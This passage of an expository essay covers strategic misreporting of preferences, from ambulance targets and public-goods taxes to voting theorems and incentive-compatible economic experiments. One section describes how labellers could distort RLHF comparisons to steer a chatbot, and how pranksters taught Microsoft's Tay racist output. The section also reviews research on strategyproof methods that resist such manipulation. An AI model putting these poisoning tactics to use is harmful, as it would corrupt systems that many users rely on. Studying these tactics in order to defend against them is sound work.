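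The improvement was narrow. Services had no target for reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and the number that reached 75 per cent of these calls in that time stayed at one throughout. A weaker target, which counted for less in the ratings, required services to reach 95 per cent of less urgent calls within 14 minutes in cities or 19 minutes in the countryside. The number meeting it fell from 13 to 11 by 2003–04, and then to 7 in the six months after the government dropped it.

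Targets without consequences tend to achieve little. *Learning From the European Experience of Using Targets to Improve Population Health* reports that England set public health targets in 1992, but an evaluation found that by 1997 they had a "negligible" effect on local policy. Bevan and Hamblin describe an American experiment in which researchers published a report on care quality at some Wisconsin hospitals, gave a similar report privately to the managers of others, and gave a third group no report. The hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than the other two groups. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that a measure nobody has a reason to game is unlikely to change anything, so governments should plan from the start to detect gaming.

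### Looking better and hiding a preference

An ambulance service that alters its recorded response times and a shopper who refuses a cake she wants are both trying to change an observer's estimate, but the shopper's distortion is harder to deal with.

Almost every ambulance service wants to look faster, so a sceptical government at least knows which way to adjust the figures. Workers facing rising production targets want to look slower, so the adjustment goes the other way. With preferences, the direction can differ from person to person, because some shoppers want a discount and others want better service. If half of a shop's customers exaggerate and half understate by the same amount, the shop will estimate average demand correctly. But it will misjudge individual customers just as badly as if they were all exaggerating by different amounts, because the weight in Frankel and Kartik's model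 depends on how much subjects differ in gaming, regardless of the average.

A government can check a performance measure against independent evidence by timing ambulances, surveying patients, or giving pupils a different test on the same subject. There is no such evidence of how much a listener likes sea shanties, unless someone can observe what she plays when she believes nobody will use the information.

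Pressure on a performance measure can improve the thing it measures. An ambulance that arrives sooner may save a life, even if the manager cared only about the star rating. But a customer who buys less coffee to keep the price down still wants as much coffee as before, so the shop loses information about what the customer wants.

Opinion surveys about public services measure a service's performance by asking people what they think of it. Campbell expected that respondents would soon know how officials meant to use their answers, and that local political organisations would then campaign for particular answers, as they campaign for votes before elections. He also predicted that people would exaggerate their complaints. For example, a resident who is fairly happy with her bus service may call it terrible if she thinks the city will spend more on the routes with the angriest passengers.

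## When one person's data decide for many

The resident who exaggerates her complaints about the bus also affects other passengers, because her answer helps set the budget they share. When an observer combines many people's preferences into one decision, each person has a reason to distort their own data to change what everybody gets.

Paul Samuelson, who founded the theory of revealed preference, described this problem in 1954. He was studying what economists now call public goods, which many people can use at once without leaving less for others. Economic Sociology's *Chicago is not so much a place as a state of mind* (2017) quotes his warning that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals" by pretending to be less interested in such a good than they are.

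Suppose three neighbours are considering a street lamp that costs $90. It is worth $20 to the first, $25 to the second and $60 to the third, or $105 in total, so it is worth buying. If they share the cost in proportion to what each says the lamp is worth to her, the third will pay about $51. If she says $45 instead of $60, they will still get the lamp and she will pay only $45. But if the others also understate its value, the total will fall below $90 and they won't get the lamp.

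They could agree to pay $30 each instead and build the lamp if the stated values add up to at least $90. The third neighbour now has a reason to exaggerate, because her share no longer depends on what she says. The other two would pay more than the lamp is worth to them, so they will say it is worth nothing.

According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, Samuelson suggested that one might indoctrinate people to report their valuations honestly, but he did not expect them to obey and offered no workable alternative.

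### A shared thermostat

Some shared decisions involve no payment. Suppose three people share an office. Each works there alone one day a week, and the thermostat records the temperature she chooses. When all three are in, it sets the temperature to the average of their choices. Their ideal temperatures are 18, 20 and 25 degrees, so if they choose naively, it sets the temperature to 21.

The first person would prefer 18 on the shared days. She can get it by setting the thermostat to 9 when she is alone, because the average of 9, 20 and 25 is 18.

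The others can do the same. If the dial runs from 10 to 30 and all three care only about the shared days, the first sets it to 10, the second to 20 and the third to 30, for an average of 20. None of them can do better by changing only her own setting, but two of the three records are badly wrong. The outcome also depends on the dial's limits, which have nothing to do with anyone's comfort. If the dial ran from 0 to 25, the second and third would both set it to 25, the first would set it to 4, and the average would be the 18 degrees she wants.

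The thermostat could instead use the median, the middle of the three temperatures. If everyone chooses naively, the median is 20. The first person can't lower it, because 20 is still in the middle when she chooses 9. She can change it only by choosing something above 20, which would make the office warmer. The third person can only make it colder, and the second already has what she wants. The median rule is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no one can do better than by choosing naively, whatever the others do.

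This works because each person has one ideal temperature and likes the office less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. The median rule ignores how much people care. Even if 20 degrees made the third person ill and the other two would hardly notice a change, the thermostat would stay at 20.

### Why voting rules are open to manipulation

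In many decisions, the options have no natural order from low to high. Suppose a rule picks one winner from everyone's rankings of the options. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently proved that if at least three options can win, and people may rank them in any order, the only strategyproof rule of this kind is a dictatorship, in which the same person always gets her favourite.

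A town with three voters shows why. They are choosing between a park, a pool and a library.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Park | Pool | Library |
| Beth | Pool | Library | Park |
| Carla | Library | Park | Pool |

Suppose the rule picks any option that two voters put first. Here they all have different first choices, so the rule has to break the deadlock, and whichever option it picks, somebody can gain by lying. If it picks the park, Beth gets her last choice. She can make the library win by claiming it as her favourite, because Carla puts it first too. If the rule picks the pool, Carla can get the park by claiming it as her favourite, and if it picks the library, Ann can get the pool in the same way.

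A dictatorship avoids this because it ignores what the other two agree on. The full proof also covers rules that don't follow majorities. Roughly, it shows that a strategyproof rule must decide between any two options using only how people rank those two. Kenneth Arrow had already proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet this condition while respecting unanimous preferences and staying consistent.

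The theorem guarantees only that somebody could gain by lying in at least one situation. It doesn't show that such situations are common, or that voters would recognise them. It also doesn't apply when only two options can win, where a simple majority vote is strategyproof. Drawing one voter's name from a hat and giving her what she wants is strategyproof too, but Gibbard showed in 1978 that allowing chance adds little, because the strategyproof rules are then essentially lotteries over dictatorships and choices between two fixed options.

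The two main ways to avoid this problem are to find a setting where preferences are restricted, as they are with the thermostat, and to use money.

### A tax for changing the outcome

Clarke (1971), in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods*, called the false signals that worried Samuelson the "revealed preference problem" and proposed a tax to solve it. William Vickrey had published a related scheme for ordinary goods in 1961, and Theodore Groves worked out another version independently, so economists call the family Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms. Tideman and Tullock (1976), in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*, explain Clarke's version more simply. They attribute its early neglect partly to his difficult writing style and partly to the tax itself, which they call "bizarre".

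Under this rule, a person pays the tax only if her answer changes the decision, and the tax equals what the change costs everyone else. The table applies the rule to the $90 lamp, with each neighbour paying a $30 share.

| Neighbour | Value of lamp | Gain after paying share | Combined gain of the other two | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $20 | −$10 | +$25 | 0 |
| Second | $25 | −$5 | +$20 | 0 |
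| Third | $60 | +$30 | −$15 | $15 |

The gains add up to $15, so the neighbours build the lamp. Without the third neighbour they would not have built it, because the other two lose $15 between them. She therefore pays a tax of $15 and is still $15 better off than without the lamp.

She would have paid the same tax if she had said the lamp was worth $50, but if she had said $40, there would have been no lamp and she would have lost her $15 gain. Her answer affects whether she pays the tax but not how much she pays, so she can't gain by understating the lamp's value.

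The first neighbour could stop the lamp by claiming that it was worth less than $5 to her. That would save her $10, but it would cost the other two $25, which she would have to pay as a tax. She does better to tell the truth and accept the $10 loss.

A majority vote would have rejected the lamp by two to one, even though it is worth more than it costs. The tax lets the neighbours take account of how strongly each of them feels, which the median rule can't do. But it has serious drawbacks:

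- **Collusion.** Suppose the first two neighbours agree to say that the light would keep them awake, and that each would pay $10 to avoid it. The stated values then add up to only $40, so there is no lamp. Neither pays any tax, because the other's answer would have been enough to block it.
- **Waste.** The neighbours can't keep the $15. If they shared it out equally, the first could say that the lamp was worth $10 instead of $20, which would raise the third's tax to $25 and her own refund from $5 to about $8.
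- **Uncompensated losers.** The first neighbour pays $30 for a lamp worth $20 to her. Compensating her for the loss would give her a reason to exaggerate it. Tideman and Tullock point out that the rule could even let a town demolish someone's house for a park, and they expect people to want constitutional limits on what it can decide.
- **Little reason to take part.** In a large group, one person's answer rarely changes anything. This makes refunds nearly harmless once there are more than about 100 voters, but it also means that few people will bother to work out what an option is worth to them.

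Tideman (1983), in *An experiment in the demand-revealing process*, tried the method in groups of 10 to 60 people. It was somewhat slow but otherwise easy to use. Its results differed from those of majority rule in only about a tenth of the decisions, and the efficiency gain from those reversals was small. Many participants liked being able to show how strongly they felt, but others firmly resisted giving up one person, one vote.

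Lalley and Weyl say that experience suggests Vickrey's exact scheme is usually impractical, and that economists have used the new mechanisms mainly in narrow settings such as auctions of radio spectrum and internet advertising. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, trace the development from these mechanisms to quadratic voting, where people buy votes and each extra vote costs more than the last.

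### False demands in an ordinary market

Samuelson thought that markets handled private goods, such as bread, much better than public ones. But Leonid Hurwicz showed in 1972 that traders in private goods can also gain by acting on false demands. With a limited number of traders, no procedure can always reach an efficient outcome, leave everyone at least as well off as before they traded, and make honesty each trader's best policy. (The pivotal tax makes honesty the best policy, but it leaves the first neighbour worse off and wastes $15.)

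Suppose three restaurants buy fish from a boat that has landed 12 kilos. Each restaurant values $q$ kilos at $10q - q^2/2$ dollars, so its first kilo is worth about $10 and each further kilo is worth $1 less than the one before. The restaurants submit their demands, and the boat sets the price at which it can sell the whole catch. If they report their demands honestly, the price is $6 a kilo, each buys 4 kilos, and each is $8 better off than if it had bought nothing.

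Now suppose one owner bids as though every kilo were worth $1.50 less to her. The price falls to $5.50. She gets only 3 kilos, but her benefit rises from $8 to $9. If she keeps buying this way, anyone who estimates her taste for fish from her purchases will get it wrong.

Her advantage disappears quickly as the market grows. If there are $n$ restaurants and the catch is still 4 kilos for each of them, the most one owner can gain by bidding falsely is

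$$\frac{8}{n^2-1}$$

dollars. That is $1 with three restaurants, 10 cents with nine, and less than a tenth of a cent with 99. Her bid moves the price less in a larger market, and she also has less reason to give up fish to move it.

John Roberts and Andrew Postlewaite proved in 1976 that, as the number of traders grows, the gain from acting on false demands generally shrinks towards zero, provided that a small change in demand doesn't make prices jump. This supports the old assumption that a shopper in a large market chooses naively, as long as the seller sets one price for everybody. The result doesn't support that assumption when a seller uses her record to set a price for her alone, because she is then the only buyer whose demand affects the price.

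A larger group doesn't solve the problem for public goods in the same way. If 1,000 residents share the cost of a lamp in proportion to their stated values, someone who understates hers will almost certainly get the same light and a smaller bill. *The Theory of Incentive Mechanisms and the Samuelson Critique* concludes that the usual contrast between private and public goods holds when there are many people and the procedure doesn't rely on assumptions about what they believe about each other.

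### Several people teaching one machine

Computer scientists ran into the same problem when they tried to build machines that learn what people want by watching them. In an assistance game, a robot tries to help a person but doesn't know her preferences at first. The two share a goal, so she has good reason to show the robot what she wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when one robot serves several people who want different things.

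In one simulation, two people each demonstrated a route across a small grid before a robot chose a route for both. The second person did best by demonstrating the route she really liked when their tastes overlapped, but a misleading route served her better when the first person cared about something else entirely. Gibbard's theorems apply here, with demonstrations in place of votes.

A good lie can be easy to work out. In a second paper that year with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) showed that, for one common learning method, a computer can quickly find the misleading demonstration that helps a person most. She exaggerates how much she likes or dislikes something, like the office worker who sets the thermostat to 9.

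Their remedy is to learn from behaviour that matters to people in its own right. The office worker, for example, has to sit in the cold to mislead the thermostat. If her discomfort rises with the square of the distance from her ideal temperature, and she spends as much time alone in the office as with the others, her best setting when alone is 17.1 degrees instead of 9. The shared temperature is then 20.7 degrees, close to the 21 degrees that honest settings would give.

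As with the coffee buyer, a small distortion remains because she can adjust the dial by any amount. If her choices come in separate steps, she may have no reason to distort them. Suppose people value every option at a whole number from 0 to 10, and care more than ten times as much about what they do themselves as about what the robot does later. They then lose more than 10 points by choosing a worse option and can gain at most 10 by influencing the robot. Fickinger and colleagues prove that no learning method can be manipulated in this case.

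Giving voters a direct stake in their own choices can reduce the room for manipulation even when it doesn't eliminate it. By one calculation, a third of the possible preferences in a vote with three voters and three options leave room for manipulation. The share falls to a ninth if each voter also benefits directly from the option she votes for and gives that benefit the same weight as the result of the vote.

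### Labellers who exaggerate

Developers train most chatbots partly on the choices of labellers, people who compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a program learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the program scores highly. Labellers lose almost nothing by picking the answer they like less, so they have much less to deter them from lying than the office worker does.

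Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that existing methods for combining labellers' preferences are open to manipulation. Their simplest example has two labellers and two styles of answer. Suppose the first labeller cares only about detail and the second only about friendliness. The balanced style scores 0.5 on both, and the dry style scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for friendliness.

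If both labellers are honest, the balanced style is worth 1 in total and the dry style 0.75, so the method picks the balanced one. But the first labeller can answer as though she disliked friendliness as much as she likes detail. The balanced style then appears to be worth 0 to her, and its total falls to 0.5, so the method picks the dry style instead. This raises her benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces the other labeller's from 0.5 to 0.

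A single strategic labeller can do much more damage in the worst case. Suppose 99 labellers want accurate answers. One labeller wants answers that mention a certain brand, and those answers happen to be full of emoji, which nobody cares about. She pretends to love emoji. If the method believes her, it may choose answers that are nearly worthless to everyone, including her, though still slightly better for her than the accurate ones. But this requires the other 99 to have preferences so mild that their sum only just matches the strongest preference the method will accept from one person.

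A strategyproof method would prevent this, but the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem implies that it can lead to much worse decisions for the group. Suppose each of ten labellers has a different favourite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the others. They all have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 to each. The best decision is the shared second choice, with a total value of nearly 10. A method that always follows one labeller picks her favourite, for a total of about 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method may deliver as little as one $k$th of the achievable benefit when there are $k$ labellers.

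Their own method estimates how much each labeller cares about each feature of an answer, takes the median for each feature separately, and allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. In the emoji example, the median labeller doesn't care about emoji, so the lone exaggerator achieves nothing. Labellers still have some incentive to misreport because the estimates are imperfect, but quadrupling the number of comparisons a labeller makes halves the limit on what she can gain. With enough labellers and enough comparisons from each, the method's results approach the best possible.

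The method avoids the theorem by assuming that the system can adjust each feature independently. That is a strong assumption for a chatbot, since making an answer more detailed usually makes it longer. The method also assumes that how much a labeller likes an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and it requires a record of which labeller made each judgement.

### When ordinary training resembles a fair vote

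In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) examine the simpler practice of pooling everyone's comparisons without recording who made them. They show that, on average, the trained model benefits or harms people as much as it would if it picked a labeller at random for each question and followed her choice.

The effect on incentives depends on how consistent the labellers are. Suppose each labeller always picks the answer she prefers, however slight her preference. She can't exaggerate that preference by picking the answer more often, so she can distort her choices only by voting against her own wishes. In that limit, pooled training is a strategyproof vote on each question.

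Real labellers are less consistent. The usual model assumes that the stronger a labeller's preference, the more often she picks her favourite. If one of ten labellers would honestly pick the shorter answer 60 per cent of the time, she can raise its share of the pooled votes by 4 percentage points by picking it every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a labeller always benefits from acting more certain than she is. If all the labellers do this as much as they can, the result is again the strategyproof vote, but the data no longer show how strong anyone's preferences are.

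That loss can be large when a few people care intensely about something and most lean slightly the other way, because the vote mostly follows the majority's slight preference. In theory, the outcome can be worse than the best compromise by any amount. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only a limited loss in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, because the preferences in them did not show this split between an intense minority and a mild majority.

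For their results, they assume that labellers get the same mix of questions as the finished model will, and that preferences are weighted sums of known features. They also describe a model that varies its answers in line with the labellers' choices.

### Whether labellers do this

None of these papers reports a case of labellers misreporting their preferences to steer a chatbot. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might do this to promote their own views, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also lists strategic and ideologically motivated labellers as a possibility. Wojtowicz and colleagues used real people's choices but did not test whether any were strategic.

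The closest real case in this literature is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from the people who talked to it. Fickinger and colleagues recount that pranksters took less than a day to teach it to make racist comments, by sending it many extreme messages. The pranksters knew that the system was learning and deliberately changed what it learned. But they were volunteers doing it for fun, and Tay was imitating their messages rather than estimating their preferences.

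There is better evidence that labellers' answers depend on what they believe about the system. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which a single video about what an AI agent could do significantly shifted people's preferences between its possible actions. They may have been judging which action would suit an agent of that ability, so this isn't evidence that they answered strategically.

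Most paid labellers probably have little reason to distort their answers. Each is one of many, earns the same whichever answer she picks, and may never use the finished model. An organised group with a political or commercial aim would have more to gain, like the readers who rate books to change what strangers see. Researchers could test for a motive to distort as the music-player experiment did, by telling only a random half of labellers that their answers will train a model they will have to use. If that half picked its favourites more consistently, the reason could be extra care rather than strategy, so the researchers would also need to vary how much disagreement the labellers expect from others.

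## Eliciting preferences from subjects who see the design

Labellers earn the same whichever answer they pick, so their pay gives them no reason to be truthful. Experimental economists try to give subjects a reason by setting payments so that each subject does best by answering honestly. They also explain the rules and, by convention, never deceive subjects, so the payments have to work on people who know the consequences of each answer.

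### One honest answer

In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published the procedure that Cason and Plott later used with their $2 card. In the lecture slides *ExpEcon Methods*, Healy (2026) gives a version that measures how much someone values an item, such as a mug. The subject states what the mug is worth to her, and the experimenter draws an amount of money at random. If the amount is below her stated value, she gets the mug, and otherwise she gets the money. As with the card, she does best by answering honestly, because her answer affects whether she gets the mug or the money but not the amount drawn.

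Small lies cost her little, though. If every draw from $0 to $10 is equally likely, misstating her value by $e$ dollars costs her $e^2/20$ dollars on average, or 5 cents for a $1 lie. Suppose the mug is worth $6 to her, its maker will see her answer, and each dollar she understates her value by will save her 20 cents on a later purchase. Her best answer is $4, which costs her 20 cents in the experiment and saves her 40 cents later. The procedure makes her truthful only if nothing else she cares about depends on her answer.

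It can still be useful where people would normally hide the least they would accept. Guiteras and Jack, in *Incentives, Selection and Productivity in Labor Markets*, used a simplified version with casual workers in rural Malawi. They asked workers for the lowest piece rate they would accept, and chance determined the rate on offer. Mathewson's factory workers had good reason to hide such a number, but in Malawi a low answer did not lower anyone's pay. Because workers with the same minimum received different rates, Guiteras and Jack could separate the effect of pay on effort from its effect on who took the job. Higher rates raised output but did not attract more productive workers.

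### Many questions, one payment

In most experiments, subjects answer many questions, and paying them for every answer can give them a reason to misreport their preferences. An Ohio State University overview gives the example of someone who hates risk and chooses several times between a safe treasury bill and a risky stock. She might pick the stock every time, because a collection of stocks can be fairly safe even if each one is risky.

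Healy traces the usual remedy to the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 imagined a man who feels hot and would most like a swim, then a shower, then a beer. If the man already knows he will get a swim, his choice between a shower and a beer reveals only which he would like in addition to the swim. Savage's solution, which he credited to W. Allen Wallis, was to ask the man to rank all three, then pick two at random and give him the one he ranked higher.

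Experimenters now do much the same, for example in laboratory tests of GARP, by paying for one randomly chosen question. *Incentives in Experiments* (Azrieli, Chambers and Healy, 2018) shows that this works if subjects' preferences satisfy monotonicity. Suppose there are six questions and a die decides which one counts. Monotonicity means that a subject prefers one set of answers to another if it gives her something at least as good for every roll of the die, and something better for at least one roll. Lying on question 4 changes what she gets only if the die lands on 4, and then it gives her something she likes less. So she should answer every question honestly.

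Azrieli and colleagues also prove a converse. If an experimenter assumes only monotonicity, paying for one randomly chosen question is the only incentive-compatible method, apart from small variations such as sometimes paying a fixed sum instead. Paying for every answer works under a different assumption, that a subject's favourite option from each question is also part of her favourite combination.

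Many economists once believed that random payment worked only for people who obey expected-utility theory. Monotonicity is a weaker requirement, but people can violate it. Healy gives an example based on Charles Holt's 1986 work. A lottery pays $3 or nothing with equal chances. A subject prefers the lottery to $1, but prefers $2 to the lottery. She faces both choices, and a coin flip determines which one counts.

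If she answers honestly, she has a 25 per cent chance of getting nothing. If she falsely picks the $1, she will get either $1 or $2. Someone who views the whole experiment as a single gamble, and gives extra weight to the chance of getting nothing, may prefer to lie.

A related combination of attitudes seems to be rare. In a 2007 experiment by Yoram Halevy, which Healy summarises, only 1 per cent of subjects both treated a two-stage gamble as a single gamble and cared whether they knew the odds of a bet. But Halevy paid subjects for all four of their valuations, and Healy asks whether this gave them a reason to be honest.

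The way choices are presented can also affect whether subjects reveal their true preferences. In *Separated Decisions*, Brown and Healy study lists of choices and find that random payment is incentive compatible when subjects see each choice on a separate screen, in random order. Experimenters don't usually present lists this way. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson conclude that the most popular methods for eliciting beliefs fail in practice, even though they reward honesty in theory.

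### When one answer changes the next question

The argument for random payment holds only if the experimenter fixes the questions in advance. An adaptive experiment uses each answer to choose the next question, to avoid asking about things the subject has already revealed. *Dynamically Optimized Sequential Experimentation (DOSE) for Estimating Economic Preference Parameters* describes a method that was about twice as accurate as established ones in simulations and faster to administer in a survey of 2,000 Americans.

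Healy shows that even a little adaptation in a design can remove a subject's incentive to be honest. Suppose a subject likes cake best, then pie, then fruit. She chooses one of the three, and then chooses between the remaining two. If she is honest, she picks cake and then pie, but she can also pick pie first and then cake. If each choice is equally likely to be the one she receives, she does equally well either way, so she has no incentive to be honest. If she is more likely to receive the second choice, she does better by lying.

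Subjects may distort an answer if they know they will be asked about it later. *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) considers a test-taker who also earns money for judging how likely she is to be right. Suppose she knows that one of four answers is wrong and has no idea which of the others is correct. A correct answer pays $1. She then states the probability that she was right, and receives $2 minus twice the square of her error.

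If she guesses among the three plausible answers, she expects to earn $1.89, about 33 cents for the answer and $1.56 for the judgement. If she picks the answer she knows is wrong, she can say so with certainty and collect $2. Paying for only one of the two parts at random doesn't remove this incentive, because it halves both expected totals.

### Holding out for a better offer

*Incentive Compatible Active Learning* (Echenique and Prasad, 2019) analyses this problem in experiments that measure attitudes to risk. In one example, a subject can either flip a fair coin for $1 or nothing, or take a sure amount $x$. The experimenter raises $x$ from zero and stops when the subject accepts. The accepted amount is supposed to show what the coin flip is worth to her.

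Suppose the last question is the one that counts with probability $1-x$. Otherwise an earlier question counts, and she flips the coin, because that is what she chose in all of them. If she cares only about her average winnings, accepting at $x$ is worth

$$(1-x)\,x + x\cdot\tfrac12 .$$

| Accepts at | Chance of receiving that amount | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 50% | $0.5000 |
| $0.60 | 40% | $0.5400 |
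| $0.75 | 25% | $0.5625 |
| $0.90 | 10% | $0.5400 |

A naive subject who values the coin flip at 50 cents accepts when $x$ reaches 50 cents. But she loses nothing by holding out, since at worst she flips the coin, which she likes as much as 50 cents. She does best to wait until $x$ reaches 75 cents.

An experimenter who took her choices at face value would conclude that she loves risk, because she turned down sure amounts larger than the coin flip pays on average. The mistake can be worse for cautious people. Suppose a subject values an amount $x$ at $\sqrt{x}$, so the coin flip is worth only 25 cents to her. Her best plan is to refuse sure amounts until they reach about 59 cents, so she too would seem to love risk.

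Echenique and Prasad point out that the experimenter can still recover a subject's true attitude to risk, because people who like risk more always hold out longer, so each stopping point corresponds to one attitude. Like the coffee shop's correction, this method misjudges anyone who chooses naively. If a naive subject accepts at 59 cents, the experimenter will wrongly conclude that the coin flip is worth 25 cents to her.

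### Betting against one's own forecast

Another of their examples concerns beliefs. A subject bets twice on whether it will rain, and a coin decides which bet counts. A correct first bet pays $10, whether it is on rain or no rain. To find out how confident she is, the experimenter then offers $7.50 for a correct second bet on the same outcome and $15 for a correct one on the other.

Suppose she thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent. If she is honest, she bets on dry weather both times, and her bets are worth $7 and $5.25, an average of about $6.13. If she bets on rain first, that bet is worth only $3, but she can then bet on dry weather at the better price, making the second bet worth $10.50. Her average rises to $6.75.

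Anyone who puts the chance of rain between 20 and 50 per cent gains by lying. Echenique and Prasad consider only people who think dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain, but the same arithmetic applies up to 50 per cent. By symmetry, people who put the chance between 50 and 80 per cent gain by betting on dry weather first. If only the second bet counted, everyone would gain by lying except those who thought the chances were exactly even.

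| Bets, in order | Chance of rain if subject is naive | Chance of rain if subject is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, dry | Below 33% | Below 20% |
| Dry, rain | 33–50% | 50–80% |
| Rain, dry | 50–67% | 20–50% |
| Rain, rain | Above 67% | Above 80% |

The strategic subjects still separate into four groups, so an experimenter who knew that everyone was strategic could read their beliefs from the last column. If some subjects are naive and others are not, "rain, dry" could indicate a belief anywhere from 20 to 67 per cent.

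### Adaptive questions that survive manipulation

A binary search is quicker than raising the sure amount step by step. It starts in the middle and halves the range after each answer, so it can find the right step out of 1,000 in about 10 questions. But subjects can easily exploit it if they are paid according to their answer to a randomly chosen question.

Suppose the sure amounts run from $1 to $7, and a lottery is worth $3 to a subject who cares only about her average winnings. If she chooses honestly, she accepts $4, refuses $2 and accepts $3, and her three choices are worth $3.33 on average. If she acts as though the lottery were worth $5, she refuses $4 and then accepts offers of $6 and $5, which raises her average to $4.67.

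Echenique and Prasad's solution is to base the subject's payment only on the amount at which the search ends. She receives that amount with a probability the experimenter set for it in advance, and otherwise she plays the lottery. If the probability falls steeply enough as the amount rises, a subject whose true value is one of the listed amounts will overstate it by exactly one step, which the experimenter can correct for.

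"Steeply enough" is a demanding condition. With ten equal steps and a subject who cares only about average winnings, the proof requires the probability to fall at least twentyfold with each step. Five steps up, the probability would be less than one in three million, so she would almost certainly play the lottery whatever she said. A gentler rule, such as the $1-x$ in the coin-flip example, gives her more reason to think about her answers but leaves the experimenter a larger exaggeration to correct.

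Healy recommends paying the subject as though the experimenter had asked every question on a fixed list. Once the search has found her switching point, the experimenter draws one of the seven amounts at random and gives her whichever option that switching point implies she would have chosen. Answering honestly is then worth $4.43 to her on average, compared with $4.29 if she pretends to value the lottery at $5. This is the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure again, except that she answers three questions instead of stating a number.

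For beliefs about several possible outcomes, Echenique and Prasad use a scoring rule, a formula that pays a forecaster according to the probability she gave to what actually happened. Under the spherical scoring rule, someone who reports probabilities $\beta_1,\dots,\beta_n$ receives

$$\frac{\beta_i}{\sqrt{\beta_1^2+\dots+\beta_n^2}}$$

if outcome $i$ occurs. A subject who thinks the chance of rain is 30 per cent expects 0.762 if she reports 30 per cent, 0.752 if she reports 20, and 0.707 if she reports 50.

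In one method, the subject never has to report a probability. Each question offers her two sets of payments, each of which is what the payment rule would give someone with a particular belief. Her choice rules out the beliefs that contradict it, and the experimenter builds the next question from those that remain. Only her last choice determines what she is paid. If she acts on a false belief throughout, that choice will be between payments that suit the false belief, which are worth less to her than those she would have reached by answering honestly. She might still gain slightly by lying, but less so as the questions become more precise.

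With $n$ possible outcomes, this takes roughly $\sqrt{n}\log n$ times as many questions as a simple search that estimates each probability in turn. But the simple search fails if only the last answer determines the payoff. Whatever a subject believes, she should then claim that the last outcome on the list is almost certain, so that the experimenter offers her a large sure sum in place of a bet on it. Subjects with different beliefs therefore give the same answers, and the experimenter can't infer what they believe.

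Echenique and Prasad also have a method for many other kinds of preference. The experimenter lists possible types and assigns each one the option that suits it best. The subject compares these options one at a time, always keeping the one she prefers, and receives the last one she keeps. Lying can only leave her with something worse. But the number of questions can grow exponentially. Ten characteristics with ten possible values each make ten billion types. Echenique and Prasad see no clear way to shorten the list without assuming more about people's preferences, though they don't prove it impossible.

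### Whether subjects see through the design

Some methods make the link between questions obvious. In 1996 Peter Wakker and Daniel Deneffe proposed measuring utility with a chain of questions, each built from the previous answer. For example, a subject might state the prize $r$ that would make a coin flip between $r$ and $10 as good as one between $50 and $20. If she cares only about her average winnings, her true answer is $60, and the next question replaces the $50 with $60. If she says $160 instead, the top prizes in both of the next question's gambles are $100 larger, so each gamble is worth $50 more on average.

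The Prince method, which Johnson and colleagues published in 2021, removes this temptation. Before the questions begin, each subject draws a sealed envelope that describes one complete choice, such as a choice between two gambles. She answers by instructing the experimenter what to pick for her when the envelope is opened. If her instructions don't cover that choice, she decides on the spot. She can see that her answers cannot change what is in the envelope.

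The experimenter has to prepare the envelopes by guessing which choices the chain will produce. When the method's developers tried it on Wakker and Deneffe's questions, the subjects' answers settled eight of the nine envelopes they opened. If the answers did not settle many of the envelopes, they would have little effect on the subjects' pay, and subjects would have less reason to answer carefully.

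Other researchers rely on subjects not noticing the link between their early answers and later questions. A few years after his paper with Prasad, Echenique himself used a chained design in *I Choose For You* (Agranov, Echenique and Saito, 2026), which compared how people choose for themselves and for others. Some early answers set the amounts in later questions. The three researchers argue that participants could hardly have detected this, because the questions came in a partly random order and a formula disguised the earlier answers. They also report that participants' attitudes to risk and delay looked much like those in previous studies. That makes widespread manipulation unlikely, but this comparison could not reveal a few manipulators or a small shift in answers.

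Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2018), who created DOSE, argue similarly in *Loss Attitudes in the U.S. Population* that to manipulate the method, people would have to realise that the questions adapt, which nobody tells them, and then work out how to steer them. As a precaution, the study limited the top prize in every second question on risk.

The best evidence comes from a similar method called BROAD. *Bayesian Rapid Optimal Adaptive Design (BROAD)* (Ray, Golovin and colleagues, 2019) reports that subjects would find the method hard to manipulate and that there was no sign of anyone doing so. According to Chapman and colleagues, an earlier version of that work included a calculation that even a subject who could foresee every question would earn only 8 per cent more over ten questions than one who answered each without looking ahead. Telling subjects that they could manipulate the questions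 did not raise their average earnings, and most said they hadn't tried to.

This is reassuring about complicated designs that offer little to gain from lying, but less so about simple ones. Lying raises a subject's winnings by about 10 per cent in the rain example and by 40 per cent in the binary search, and anyone who repeated either task a few times could discover how. Porat's shoppers, for instance, began to hold back once they had seen the price respond.

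Relying on confusion also conflicts with economists' practice of explaining their experiments. Subjects can't check that answering honestly is best for them if they don't know how the questions work. Chapman and colleagues therefore suggest two safeguards for experiments with higher stakes. One is to draw the question that determines payment from all possible questions at the end, and to ask it then if the subject hasn't already answered it. The other is to use her answers to predict what she would choose in a question she never saw, and pay her accordingly. This second method gives her a reason to be honest only if the experimenter's model of her preferences is right.

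### Surveys that may change a price or a policy

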